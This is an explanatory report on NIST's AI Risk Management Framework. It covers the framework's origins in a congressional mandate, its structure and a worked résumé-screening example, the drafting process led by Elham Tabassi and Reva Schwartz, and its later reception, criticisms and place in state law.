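# Who wrote NIST's AI Risk Management Framework: Elham Tabassi, Reva Schwartz and the NIST team

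## What is the AI Risk Management Framework, and why did NIST write it?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence systems. It is for organisations of any size, in any industry, that build, buy or use AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. Elham Tabassi led the team that wrote it, and Reva Schwartz led the team's work on bias.

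NIST develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. It cannot fine a company or pull a product from the market, and a firm that ignores the AI RMF breaks no NIST rule. However, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?*, courts already use the framework to judge whether a company took reasonable care. The AI program of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) led the project, according to the agency's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*.

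### The order from Congress

Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Act was one division of the much larger defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* records, and it became law on January 1, 2021. Under the section now in the U.S. Code, NIST's director had two years to "work to develop, and periodically update" a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". That put the deadline at January 1, 2023, so NIST came in 25 days late. (Read strictly, the director only had to "work to develop" a framework by then, and the delay may not count as a missed deadline at all.)

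Congress wanted the framework to include standards, guidelines and best practices for developing trustworthy AI systems, assessing them and mitigating their risks. It also wanted common definitions for a dozen aspects of trustworthiness, from explainability to ethics. It told NIST to align the framework with international standards where appropriate and not to require any particular technology product. Most of this is in the finished document. Congress also asked for case studies, but version 1.0 has none, and NIST instead points to a web page with examples of how organisations use the framework.

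The groundwork began before the statute, in February 2019, when President Trump ordered NIST to plan how the federal government should take part in developing technical standards for AI (NIST, *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*). NIST finished that plan in August 2019. The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, published its final report in March 2021. When NIST opened its public consultation that July with a notice in the Federal Register (2021), it described the framework as consistent with both the plan and the commission's recommendations.

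NIST already had a Cybersecurity Framework and a Privacy Framework, but its team argued in an appendix to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) that AI systems go wrong in ways that guidance for ordinary software does not cover. The data behind a system may misrepresent the setting in which people use it, or become outdated. Large pre-trained models can fail in ways that are hard to predict, and testers may not know what to test. In NIST's view, the existing guidance could not adequately manage harmful bias, confront the risks of generative AI, or comprehensively address attacks specific to machine learning, such as extracting a copy of a model.

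### What the document contains

NIST adapted its definition of risk from an international standard, ISO 31000. The framework defines risk as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and of the size of its consequences. For harms, risk is a function of how bad the event would be and how likely it is, but NIST does not specify the function. The textbook method is to multiply the two, which makes a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1 million equal to a certain loss of $10,000. An organisation could instead use a grid of high, medium and low ratings. The definition also covers good consequences, so managing risk includes looking for benefits.

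The other basic idea is trustworthiness, which NIST breaks into seven characteristics. Each has a matching subcategory under the Measure function. A subcategory is a single numbered outcome, the smallest unit of the framework.

| Characteristic | Meaning in plain terms | Subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system does its intended job, and keeps doing it under expected conditions | Measure 2.5 |
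| Safe | The system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Measure 2.6 |
| Secure and resilient | The system withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them | Measure 2.7 |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, which accountability requires | Measure 2.8 |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what an output means in context | Measure 2.9 |
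| Privacy-enhanced | Design choices protect anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their information | Measure 2.10 |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation looks for harmful bias and discrimination and addresses them | Measure 2.11 |

Most of Congress's dozen terms appear in this list, though some are merged. Robustness, for instance, is part of "valid and reliable". Ethics is not a separate characteristic. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest, since a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy however private or transparent it is. The characteristics can also conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, and a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. NIST gives little advice on resolving these tradeoffs. It says that analysis can reveal them, but that the organisation has to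 choose according to its own values and be able to justify the choice.

The practical part of the document is the Core, four groups of activities that NIST calls functions. Govern covers the policies, lines of responsibility and culture of the whole organisation. The other three apply to a particular AI system. Map establishes what the system is for and whom it could affect, Measure tests it, and Manage covers decisions about what to do with the results. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories, and the categories into 72 subcategories. Govern has 6 categories and 19 subcategories, Map has 5 and 18, Measure has 4 and 22, and Manage has 4 and 13.

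The subcategories describe outcomes. Govern 1.6, for example, begins "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems", and the organisation decides what those mechanisms should be. It may also choose only some of the 72 subcategories. NIST expects most users to start with Govern, move on to Map and then to Measure or Manage, and return to each function as the system and its setting change.

### Why NIST sets no level of acceptable risk

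None of the framework's 72 subcategories sets a number that a system must reach. NIST explicitly declines to prescribe risk tolerance, meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, mainly because acceptable risk depends on the application. An error rate that is acceptable in a film recommender could be intolerable in a tool that reads X-rays. Tolerances also differ between organisations and shift as laws and norms change. NIST tells organisations to follow any limit already set by a law or an industry rule, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves where none exists.

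Congress's mandate was another reason not to set a single threshold for every sector. Congress had asked for a voluntary framework covering trustworthy AI in general, and such a threshold would have been hard to defend technically and would have looked much like regulation.

NIST comes closest to setting a limit when it says that if a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", such as when severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe ..." until the organisation can manage the risk. But the organisation decides whether its own system has reached that point. NIST also concedes that this kind of framework may be hard to apply in some settings until people work out how to specify a risk tolerance for those settings.

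### A worked example: screening résumés

Suppose a logistics company wants to buy a tool that scores job applications and passes the highest-scoring ones to a recruiter. NIST lists hiring as a use that could have its own profile, a version of the AI RMF adapted to one setting. The company picks the framework's subcategories that matter most for this purchase.

The company starts with Govern, before looking at any product. Under Govern 1.1, it lists the laws that apply to automated hiring. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook page for this function, gives nondiscrimination as an example of such a requirement. Under Govern 1.6, the company enters the tool in its inventory of AI systems. Under Govern 2.3, it records which executive is responsible for the decision to deploy, such as the head of human resources. Govern 6.1 concerns third parties, so the company writes down what it will require of any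 vendor, including access to test results.

The Map records describe the tool and its setting. The entry for Map 1.1 gives the tool's purpose (ranking applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs) and the people affected, most of whom will never see it. For Map 2.1, the company notes that the tool is a classifier trained on past hiring decisions, and for Map 2.2, that it performs poorly on unusual résumé formats. For Map 3.5, the company describes how a recruiter can overrule a score.

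Map 5.1 takes more thought because the company estimates the likelihood and size of each possible impact. Discrimination is the obvious one, and NIST's three categories of bias help locate it. Past managers may have favoured men, which is systemic bias. The training data may contain few women, which is statistical bias. Recruiters may defer to a score because it looks objective, which is human-cognitive bias.

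The company also has to set its risk tolerance, under Map 1.5. It borrows the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment guidelines and appears in NIST's *Managing Bias in AI* (SP 1270, 2022). If one race, sex or ethnic group is selected at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the rule treats that as a sign of adverse impact. Once the company has documented all this, it can make a first decision on whether to go ahead. NIST suggests that it also consider alternatives without AI at this stage, which here might mean hiring another recruiter.

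The company then runs the tool on 700 old applications, 400 from men and 300 from women. The tool passes 120 men (30%) and 63 women (21%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.70, which is below 0.80. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors wide, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The company records both results under Measure 2.11, because the first shows the size of the disparity and the second shows the strength of the evidence for it. NIST noted in SP 1270 that federal appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must show both.

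Even if pass rates were equal, the company would still need evidence under Measure 2.5 that high scorers make better supervisors. Under Measure 1.1, it also documents what it cannot measure, such as the effect on applicants with disabilities, who may not have disclosed them.

Under Manage 1.1 the company decides whether to proceed, and on these results it should not, at least not yet. Under Manage 1.3 it can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk, and it chooses to mitigate. It finds that the tool marks down applicants with career gaps, and the vendor removes that feature. In a second test 78 of the 300 women pass, or 26%, while the men's rate stays at 30%. The ratio is now 0.87, and the company deploys the tool. For Manage 1.4 it documents the remaining risk, including the four-point gap and the untested effect on disabled applicants. For Manage 2.4 it names the person who can switch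 the tool off, and for Manage 4.1 it sets out how it will monitor pass rates and how applicants can appeal.

The 0.80 threshold that ruled out the first version of the tool came from outside the AI RMF. If the company had written 0.60 at Map 1.5, it could have deployed that version and still filled in every one of these records. The problem might have come to light under employment law, but following the framework would only have left a record of who chose the threshold.

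### The companion resources

The framework's seventy-two outcomes are hard to act on without instructions, so NIST wrote the Playbook, an online companion with suggestions for every subcategory. Schwartz told the news outlet Nextgov that it is "meant to help people navigate the framework" (Washington Technology, *NIST to Release New Playbook for AI Best Practices*, 2022). NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as suit them.

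The logistics company would have wanted the entry for Measure 2.11, on the Playbook page NIST's *Measure*. In shortened form it looks like this:

| Part of the entry | Content for Measure 2.11 |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results |
| Suggested actions (a selection) | Define acceptable differences in performance between groups. Decide what to do if disparities exceed them. Work with affected communities to identify groups that need separate analysis. |
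| Questions to document (a selection) | Does the system unfairly advantage or disadvantage a social group, and how did the organisation mitigate this? How often should it recheck the system? |
| References | About thirty works on fairness and bias, SP 1270 among them |

The entry is far more concrete than the framework's one-line outcome, and it lists several fairness metrics to choose from. The organisation must still decide what difference is acceptable.

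Crosswalks are tables that match parts of the AI RMF to parts of another standard or law, for organisations that already follow that other document. One covers the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. For Measure 2.11, NIST lists two clauses from that draft: B.5.4, on assessing a system's impact on individuals and groups, and B.5.5, on assessing its impact on society. A company that has done those assessments for ISO can look there first for material to reuse, but it may still have more to do. NIST also lists B.5.4 for more than a dozen other subcategories, including ones on team diversity and the limits of a system's intended use, so a match shows little more than that the two texts overlap in subject.

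The Roadmap lists priority research and further guidance that NIST had not yet completed and that outsiders could contribute to. When NIST published version 1.0, for example, it had not yet evaluated whether using the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy, and it left the methods for evaluating this to future work.

NIST opened the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center on March 30, 2023, to help organisations put the framework into practice and to support international alignment with it. The center's website brings together the Playbook, a web edition of the framework, crosswalks and the examples of use. In slides also titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, NIST listed profiles, a glossary of AI risk terms, a tracker for AI standards and a hub for metrics as further contents. A profile for generative AI followed in July 2024. NIST is now revising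 version 1.0 and will update the Playbook afterwards, according to the Playbook's front page.

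## How was the framework drafted, and who did the work?

NIST took 18 months to write the AI RMF, from July 2021 to January 2023. In that time it published a concept paper and two drafts, held three workshops and repeatedly asked the public for comments. The framework's publication record lists Elham Tabassi as the only author, but NIST presented a team of six at the last workshop. One of the six, Reva Schwartz, had led the research behind much of the framework's discussion of bias.

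### Eighteen months of consultation

The process began on July 29, 2021, with a request for information, a notice in which a federal agency asks the public questions before drafting anything. NIST extended the deadline to September 15 and counted 106 responses in its summary.

People from outside NIST moderated most of the panels at the first workshop, which NIST held online from October 19 to 21, 2021. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft ran the panel on technical characteristics, Jen Gennai of Google ran the one on governance, and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, ran the one on existing AI frameworks. Tabassi opened each day and moderated the closing session.

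NIST announced the concept paper on December 14, 2021 and took comments on it until January 25. At that point the team was still considering "Implementation Tiers", which in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework are four levels that describe how rigorous an organisation's risk management is. NIST left tiers out of the first draft, published on March 17, 2022, and offered to add them later if stakeholders thought they would help. Version 1.0 has no tiers, so companies get no ready-made scale for rating themselves.

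The second workshop began 12 days after the first draft came out. NIST gave each of the four functions its own panel. The Govern panel had speakers from Microsoft, Wells Fargo and Accenture, and the Measure panel included Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. NIST set aside the third day to discuss harmful bias and accepted written comments until April 29.

NIST released the second draft on August 18, 2022, with a draft Playbook that covered only Govern and Map, and asked for comments by September 29. At the third workshop, on October 18 and 19, NIST turned to how organisations would use the framework. Panels covered profiles, governance inside companies and measuring risk. Speakers included people from Google, Twitter and American Express, as well as the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Mozilla Foundation. NIST released version 1.0 three months later.

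In its release announcement, NIST reported about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations. In her published remarks for the launch, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, included in the 240 organisations those that answered the request for information, came to workshops or took part in small meetings. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, also reported her broader use of the number. It is therefore unclear how many of the 240 sent written comments on a draft. Neither figure separates industry comments from the rest.

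### What changed between the drafts

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) found that the final text largely follows the structure of the second draft. The bigger changes came between the first and second drafts.

| | First draft, March 2022 | Second draft, August 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness characteristics | Twelve, in three classes | Seven, in one list, with fairness third | The same seven, with fairness last |
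| Place of Govern | Last of the four functions | First | First |
| Meaning of "AI" | Algorithmic processes that learn from data | Machine-based systems that produce outputs for "human-defined objectives" | The same, without "human-defined" |
| Meaning of "risk" | A measure of negative influence | Probability and size of consequences, good or bad | The same as in the second draft |
| Practical advice | A planned third part of the document | A separate online Playbook | A separate online Playbook |

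The second draft widened the framework's scope with a new definition of AI, which NIST adapted from the OECD and an international standard. The new definition covers a program that decides benefit claims by hand-written rules. The first draft did not cover such a program because it does not learn from data.

In the first draft, NIST sorted characteristics into three classes: technical, socio-technical and "guiding principles". NIST counted accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience as technical, because designers control them directly and can measure them with standard tests. Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and managing bias were socio-technical, and NIST wrote that no automated process could yet measure them. Fairness, accountability and transparency were guiding principles, meaning broad social norms. This put fairness and bias in different classes, although NIST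 called the absence of harmful bias a necessary condition for fairness. In the second draft, NIST combined the two into one characteristic, with the same standing as validity or security.

Public comments partly explain this. NIST posted copies of both drafts with margin notes by Chris McClean of Avanade, an IT consultancy. On the first draft, McClean wrote that mitigating bias is "a pursuit" and that the characteristic should be fairness. NIST changed it to "fair and bias is managed" in the next version. McClean also disputed NIST's claim that trustworthiness and risk are "inversely related", which NIST then dropped. He argued that a company can gain trust just by communicating better, and that a riskier system, such as a driverless car, needs to be more trustworthy.

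A third note concerned risk thresholds, which NIST had equated with "Key Risk Indicators". McClean explained the difference using the example of a customer service chatbot. The number of customers a day who ask for a human is an indicator, and the threshold might be 20, at which point a manager reviews the system. In the second draft, NIST replaced the section on thresholds with one on risk tolerance and no longer used the term there. Other people may have made the same points, and NIST did not say whose comments it had followed.

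NIST did not follow all the suggestions it received. McClean told NIST that "privacy-enhanced" sounds like "a marketing slogan" and that "bias is managed" is not a characteristic of a system. NIST kept the first phrase and changed the second only to "with harmful bias managed". The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, commented on the concept paper and both drafts, each time asking for more on what happens after deployment, including a system's retirement. Version 1.0 has a subcategory on decommissioning, Govern 1.7, which meets at least part of that request.

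It is harder to trace Govern's move from last place to first to a comment. The first draft put Govern last, but NIST already described it as "infused throughout" the other functions, and told organisations that they could perform the functions in any order "assuming a governance structure is in place". Anyone following that advice would have begun with governance, so putting Govern first made the order of the document match the advice.

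Between the drafts, NIST also made its advice that organisations stop developing or deploying a system in extreme cases more direct. In the first draft, NIST wrote that for some unacceptable risks the question is whether to build the system at all. The second draft had nearly the wording of version 1.0. One possible influence is Tony Barrett of UC Berkeley, who co-wrote a June 2022 paper proposing guidance for NIST on catastrophic AI risks. NIST put Barrett on a panel at the third workshop and listed the paper as reading, but this was after the second draft, so the link is only a guess.

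### One listed author and a team of six

NIST's publication record lists Tabassi as the only author, so the standard citation is "Tabassi, E. (2023)". The document itself names no author. At the third workshop, NIST held a "conversation with NIST AI RMF team", and the panellists were Tabassi, Reva Schwartz, Mark Latonero, Cherilyn Pascoe, Lori Perine and Mark Przybocki. The record probably credits the leader of a group project. NIST has not said who wrote which passages, but its published workshop biographies give a fair idea of what each person could contribute.

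Latonero was a senior policy adviser on AI and international cooperation, with a background in human rights and technology. He moderated panels on international perspectives at the second workshop and on other countries' and companies' approaches at the third. He also belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, which was useful experience because the framework borrows its definition of AI and its picture of the AI lifecycle from the OECD.

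Pascoe ran the Cybersecurity Framework program. Before that, she spent more than a decade on the staff of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. She moderated the workshop's panel on profiles, which the Cybersecurity Framework already used.

Przybocki had been at NIST since 1993 and headed its Information Access Division, which runs public tests of face recognition and search technology. He was also the contact for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), the notice that extended the first comment deadline. Perine, a researcher at ITL and a doctoral candidate at the University of Maryland, studied socio-technical approaches to AI. She co-wrote SP 1270 with Schwartz and had earlier held executive positions at the White House science office.

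People other than these six also contributed. Naomi Lefkovitz of NIST moderated a session on what the team could learn from risk frameworks outside AI. Three outside fellows moderated or spoke at the third workshop: the philosopher Sina Fazelpour of Northeastern University, the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews of Clarkson University, and Kathy Baxter, who worked at Salesforce while serving as a NIST visiting fellow. Martin Stanley, whom NIST credits as a co-author of the 2024 profile for generative AI, was not on the team panel in October 2022.

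### Elham Tabassi

Tabassi joined NIST in 1999 and worked on machine learning and computer vision, mostly for biometrics. She was the principal architect of NIST Fingerprint Image Quality, a tool that scores the quality of fingerprint images. Poor images cause matching errors, so agencies can use the score to decide whether to retake a fingerprint. The tool became an international standard, and large biometric systems around the world use it. By 2022 she was chief of staff of ITL, head of its trustworthy AI program and the federal government's coordinator for AI standards.

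Fingerprint quality is much easier to measure than trustworthiness, because there is a fairly clear test of a quality score: whether images with good scores match more reliably. In *Trustworthy AI*, her written testimony to a House subcommittee on September 29, 2022, Tabassi (2022) argued that an organisation cannot decide whether to deploy an AI system on accuracy measures alone. It has to weigh them against the possible harms, and should tolerate fewer errors as the stakes rise. She also conceded that NIST's work was only "a small portion" of the research needed to test trustworthy AI.

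Locascio later said that the framework would help organisations that had adopted AI principles "to convert those principles into practice". Tabassi made that case at the hearing using the example of a cancer-screening tool, according to the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Trustworthy AI* (2023). She asked first whether the tool is accurate, then whether it works worse for some groups, and whether an attacker could interfere with it or extract patients' data from the model. Finally, the tool has to explain a finding of cancer, and a doctor, a technician and a patient each need a different explanation. A principle such as "AI should be transparent" gives little help with that last problem. Tabassi said the framework would provide a shared vocabulary for such questions and a process for measuring the answers.

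Representative Frank Lucas asked how NIST had arrived at its definition of trustworthiness. Tabassi replied that many definitions already existed and that NIST had used workshops and comments to converge on one "to the extent possible". The seven characteristics were therefore partly negotiated, which helps explain why some of them combine two qualities and why critics could object to the wording.

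Representative Don Beyer asked whether it was naive to think the rules for AI could stay voluntary indefinitely. Tabassi answered that organisations would adopt the framework if they found it valuable, and that those who had helped to write it would have a stake in it. Beyer said the matter would ultimately come back to Congress. Tabassi's answer is a good reason for such a long consultation, because NIST had no power to enforce the framework and needed organisations to want it. The need for voluntary adoption also gave NIST a reason to avoid anything a large group of users would reject.

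The other witnesses were friendly. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, praised the repeated rounds of comment and called the process a model for other agencies. Navrina Singh, head of the AI governance company Credo AI, also praised the work but wanted more attention to particular applications, and Tabassi agreed that this area still needed much work. Singh had moderated the Measure panel at the second workshop, so she was not a detached observer.

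Representative Deborah Ross raised the newer problem of image generators trained on artists' work without consent or payment. Tabassi said NIST had received comments about this and would discuss it in future drafts. Version 1.0 covers it briefly. NIST notes that training data may be subject to copyright, and Govern 6.1 and Map 4.1 mention the risk of infringing a third party's intellectual property.

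### Reva Schwartz and the report on bias

Schwartz came to AI from forensic science. She spent almost 15 years in a forensic post at the US Secret Service, did a temporary assignment at the National Security Agency and advised on forensic practice at NIST. She researched expert judgement, particularly how experts work with automated systems when the stakes are high. At ITL she was principal investigator for bias in AI. She was also the architect of the Playbook, although NIST left this out of her workshop biography in October 2022, two months after the draft Playbook appeared.

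Schwartz's main publication before the framework was SP 1270, which NIST released on March 16, 2022, a day before the first draft of the AI RMF. Unlike the framework, it names all its authors: Schwartz, Apostol Vassilev, Kristen Greene and Perine of NIST, and Andrew Burt and Patrick Hall of BNH.AI, a law firm specialising in AI. Hall moderated the Govern panel at the second workshop two weeks later. Tabassi co-wrote the 2021 draft of SP 1270 but is not named as an author on the final version.

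SP 1270 divides bias in AI into three kinds. Systemic bias comes from institutions that operate in ways that disadvantage certain groups, whether or not anyone intends it. Statistical and computational bias comes from the data and the algorithm, for instance when a sample does not represent the population. Human bias comes from how people think, for instance when they fill gaps in their knowledge. NIST's example was authorities treating someone as a more likely crime suspect because of the neighbourhood they live in.

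A remedy for one kind of bias may not affect the others. Adding more women to the training data for the logistics company's résumé tool could reduce statistical bias, but it would not correct past decisions in which managers favoured men, or stop recruiters from deferring to a score.

This is why Schwartz and her co-authors argued for a socio-technical approach. Schwartz said that organisations "often default to overly technical solutions", which miss a system's effects on society. The argument is convincing as far as it goes, but showing that technical fixes are incomplete is easier than saying how to measure what they miss. Schwartz acknowledged that the field was still emerging and that finding suitable measurements would take people from many disciplines. The report claims only to be "a first step on the roadmap" towards detailed guidance (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2022).

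Public comments changed SP 1270 more visibly than they changed the framework. The 2021 draft organised its advice around the stages of a system's life, from before design to deployment. According to Schwartz, the main difference in the final version was a new emphasis on the social setting in which people use AI, which comments from "a wide range of people and organizations" had stressed. The authors therefore paid much more attention to human and systemic bias. They also changed the start of the title from "A Proposal for" to "Towards a Standard for" identifying and managing bias.

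NIST carried the three kinds of bias into the first draft of the AI RMF, which cites SP 1270, and kept them in version 1.0, where human bias became "human-cognitive". The framework also repeats that all three can occur without discriminatory intent. In the first draft, NIST wrote that even if a system passes tests of fairness, "sometimes the harm of a system is in its existence". NIST dropped this claim from version 1.0, which makes the milder point that a system with little harmful bias may still be unfair, for example because disabled people cannot use it.

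Schwartz's influence probably reaches beyond the passages on bias. At the third workshop she moderated the panel on using the Map function through socio-technical methods, with SP 1270 on the reading list. In a passage on "human factors" in the second draft, NIST warns that a person may know the field well and still be unable to supervise an AI system they had no part in building. It recommends that organisations collect data on how often people overrule the system, and why. In version 1.0, the team gave the interaction between people and AI its own appendix. There is no record that Schwartz wrote either text, but she had studied the subject before she worked on AI bias.

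## How was the framework received, and where does it stand now?

Companies, trade associations and members of both parties in Congress welcomed the AI RMF. Civil-rights groups wanted stronger measures than a voluntary guide could offer, as did researchers worried about catastrophic risk. NIST is now revising version 1.0, and the Trump administration has told the agency to remove three subjects from it. No revised version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

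### Industry, advocates and Congress

Microsoft was one of the framework's most enthusiastic corporate supporters. In *Governing AI* (May 2023), it urged governments to build on the AI RMF and suggested using federal purchasing to spread it. A year later, it organised its first transparency report on responsible AI around the framework's four core functions. Workday, which sells HR software, matched its practices to the framework, and NIST published the result as an example of use. Both companies already had AI governance programmes, so their support is weak evidence that the framework changes what companies do.

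Victoria Espinel, head of the trade association BSA | The Software Alliance, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that Congress should require risk management programmes and impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. BSA has recommended the AI RMF as a basis for such programmes. A law of that kind would suit companies that already follow the framework, though this does not make it a bad idea.

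Among civil-society groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center reviewed the Playbook in a 2023 series, *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, and picked out the suggestions that organisations could most readily act on. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wanted binding rules. Its model Online Civil Rights Act, published in December 2023, would prohibit algorithmic discrimination and require independent evaluations before deployment. The proposal was not a response to NIST, but it would remove the discretion that the AI RMF leaves to organisations.

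Tony Barrett's group at UC Berkeley kept NIST's structure and wrote stricter guidance within it. Their 2022 paper on high-consequence risks recommended that impact assessments cover catastrophic outcomes and foreseeable misuse. In November 2023, Barrett, Jessica Newman, Brandie Nonnecke and colleagues published a full profile for general-purpose AI systems and foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, and they updated it in January 2025. In it, they tell developers to set limits on unacceptable risk, use red teams (testers who attack the system), and track serious risks that nobody can yet measure.

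Senators Jerry Moran, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill in November 2023 to make federal agencies use the framework. Two Democrats, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, and two Republicans, Zach Nunn and Marcus Molinaro, introduced a House version in January 2024. Beyer had asked Tabassi whether it was naive to expect AI rules to stay voluntary. His bill would have made the framework mandatory for agencies, but not for private companies in general. Neither bill passed before that Congress ended in January 2025.

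### The main criticisms

The most obvious complaint about the framework is that nobody has to follow it. Congress asked for a voluntary framework, so NIST can't be faulted for writing one, but that does not help a job applicant rejected by a badly tested tool. Legislatures and courts, rather than NIST, can attach legal consequences to the framework, and a legislature can later remove them.

Critics also object that the AI RMF sets no risk thresholds, so the logistics company could have approved its first résumé tool just by choosing a looser limit. NIST replies that acceptable risk depends on the use. This is a convincing argument against a single limit for every industry, but less so against a limit for one industry or one severe hazard, which a regulator or experts could at least propose.

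A sector can go much further. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has written a framework for examiners evaluating banks' AI, with illustrative risk tiers and a method for assigning them (OCC 2026). The Berkeley profile for general-purpose models instead calls for developers to set their thresholds under Map 1.5. This only partly answers the objection, because the developer still chooses the threshold.

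A third criticism is that organisations cannot reliably measure many of the framework's outcomes. NIST largely concedes this in version 1.0, citing a lack of agreed metrics, differences between laboratory tests and real use, opaque systems, and the difficulty of finding a human baseline for comparison. It adds that a risk that cannot be measured is not necessarily high or low. This is sound advice, but an organisation that follows the Measure function faithfully could still be left with many risks it cannot measure.

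The remedy is better measurement science, and in April 2023 the AI company Anthropic urged Congress to fund more of it at NIST. Nearly four years after version 1.0, NIST was still drafting methods for the kind of testing that the framework's Measure function calls for. According to NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, a web page updated in September 2026, the agency was taking comments until October 6 on a draft called the TEVV-Athlon Framework. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and "SI" is the government's new abbreviation for AI, explained below. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on another draft. "Uplift" usually means the extra ability an AI system gives someone attempting a task, such as finding a flaw in software.

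Finally, critics say that NIST finished the framework before general-purpose models spread. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks before version 1.0 came out. An appendix mentions large pre-trained models and generative AI, but the Map function works best when an organisation knows what a system is for. The logistics company could answer Map 1.1 in one line, with "ranking applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs". A company that sells a general-purpose model can't do that, because its customers will find uses it never considered.

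NIST responded with the Generative AI Profile in July 2024, and the Berkeley profile addresses the same gap by asking developers to identify reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses. Both show that the four functions can be applied to newer systems. It is less clear whether the functions are adequate for AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. An agent with access to email and a bank account can cause harm through a long series of individually harmless steps, which a one-time list of uses would easily miss.

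### Who uses it, and does it reduce harm?

There is no official count of the framework's users. NIST doesn't register or certify them, unlike the independent bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Adoption would be hard to measure even with a well-designed survey, because NIST lets organisations choose which of the 72 subcategories to use. A firm that has adopted five and a firm that has adopted all of them could both truthfully say they use the AI RMF. To get useful answers, researchers would have to ask which subcategories a firm applies, to which systems, and what records it can produce.

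The public examples show that some organisations use the framework, but not how many. Organisations such as Workday describe their own work, and those with a poor experience have little reason to publicise it. To make such accounts easier to compare, Ravit Dotan and colleagues, including Jeanna Matthews, one of the outside fellows at NIST's third workshop, proposed a maturity model in 2024. It is a questionnaire based on the AI RMF, with guidelines for scoring the answers. The model partly replaces the tiers that NIST had dropped, although a high score would still reflect a company's procedures and not the effects of its systems.

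The Berkeley group tested whether its guidance was workable by applying a draft of its profile to four models, using public information: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. This is a reasonable check on whether an outsider can apply the guidance, but it could not show that a developer who followed the guidance would have built a safer model.

There appears to be no study showing that using the AI RMF reduces harm. Researchers could test this by, for example, following 40 companies that use similar hiring tools, having half of them adopt the framework a year before the rest, and comparing the gaps in pass rates and the number of qualified applicants rejected. Without such a study, the case for the framework rests on the plausible idea that organisations catch more problems when they look for them and put someone in charge.

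### References in law

Colorado gave the framework its most prominent legal role and then removed it. The state's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" systems used in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. It required companies deploying these systems to run a risk management programme, and named the AI RMF as one of the standards for judging whether that programme was reasonable. A company that found and corrected its own violation could also defend itself by showing it had followed the framework or an equivalent.

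No company ever got to use that defence, because the Colorado act was "never implemented", as Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* (2026). The state postponed the act from February to June 2026, and in April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

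The replacement applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and does not mention NIST or the AI RMF. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the logistics company would have to tell Colorado applicants that it uses an automated tool. If the tool materially influenced a rejection, the company would have 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language. The applicant could then ask for a human review, which the company would have to offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must not default to the tool's output. This requirement responds directly to what Schwartz called human bias.

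The company must also keep records for three years, and its AI RMF files would help. But the new act does not require the company to compare pass rates for men and women, so it could send every notice on time and never discover the 0.70 ratio. Colorado's anti-discrimination law still applies, and under the act, using an automated tool is no excuse for breaking that law.

Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce praised NIST's process at the 2022 hearing but has been much less happy with Colorado's binding rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to wait at least twelve months after publishing final rules before applying them. The state had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding. The contrast suggests that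 industry supports the AI RMF partly because it is voluntary.

Texas law still refers to NIST's work. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, including intentional unlawful discrimination. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework. The Texas Legislature had no regular session in 2026 to amend this. The act refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so if NIST rewrites it, the standard in Texas changes without new legislation.

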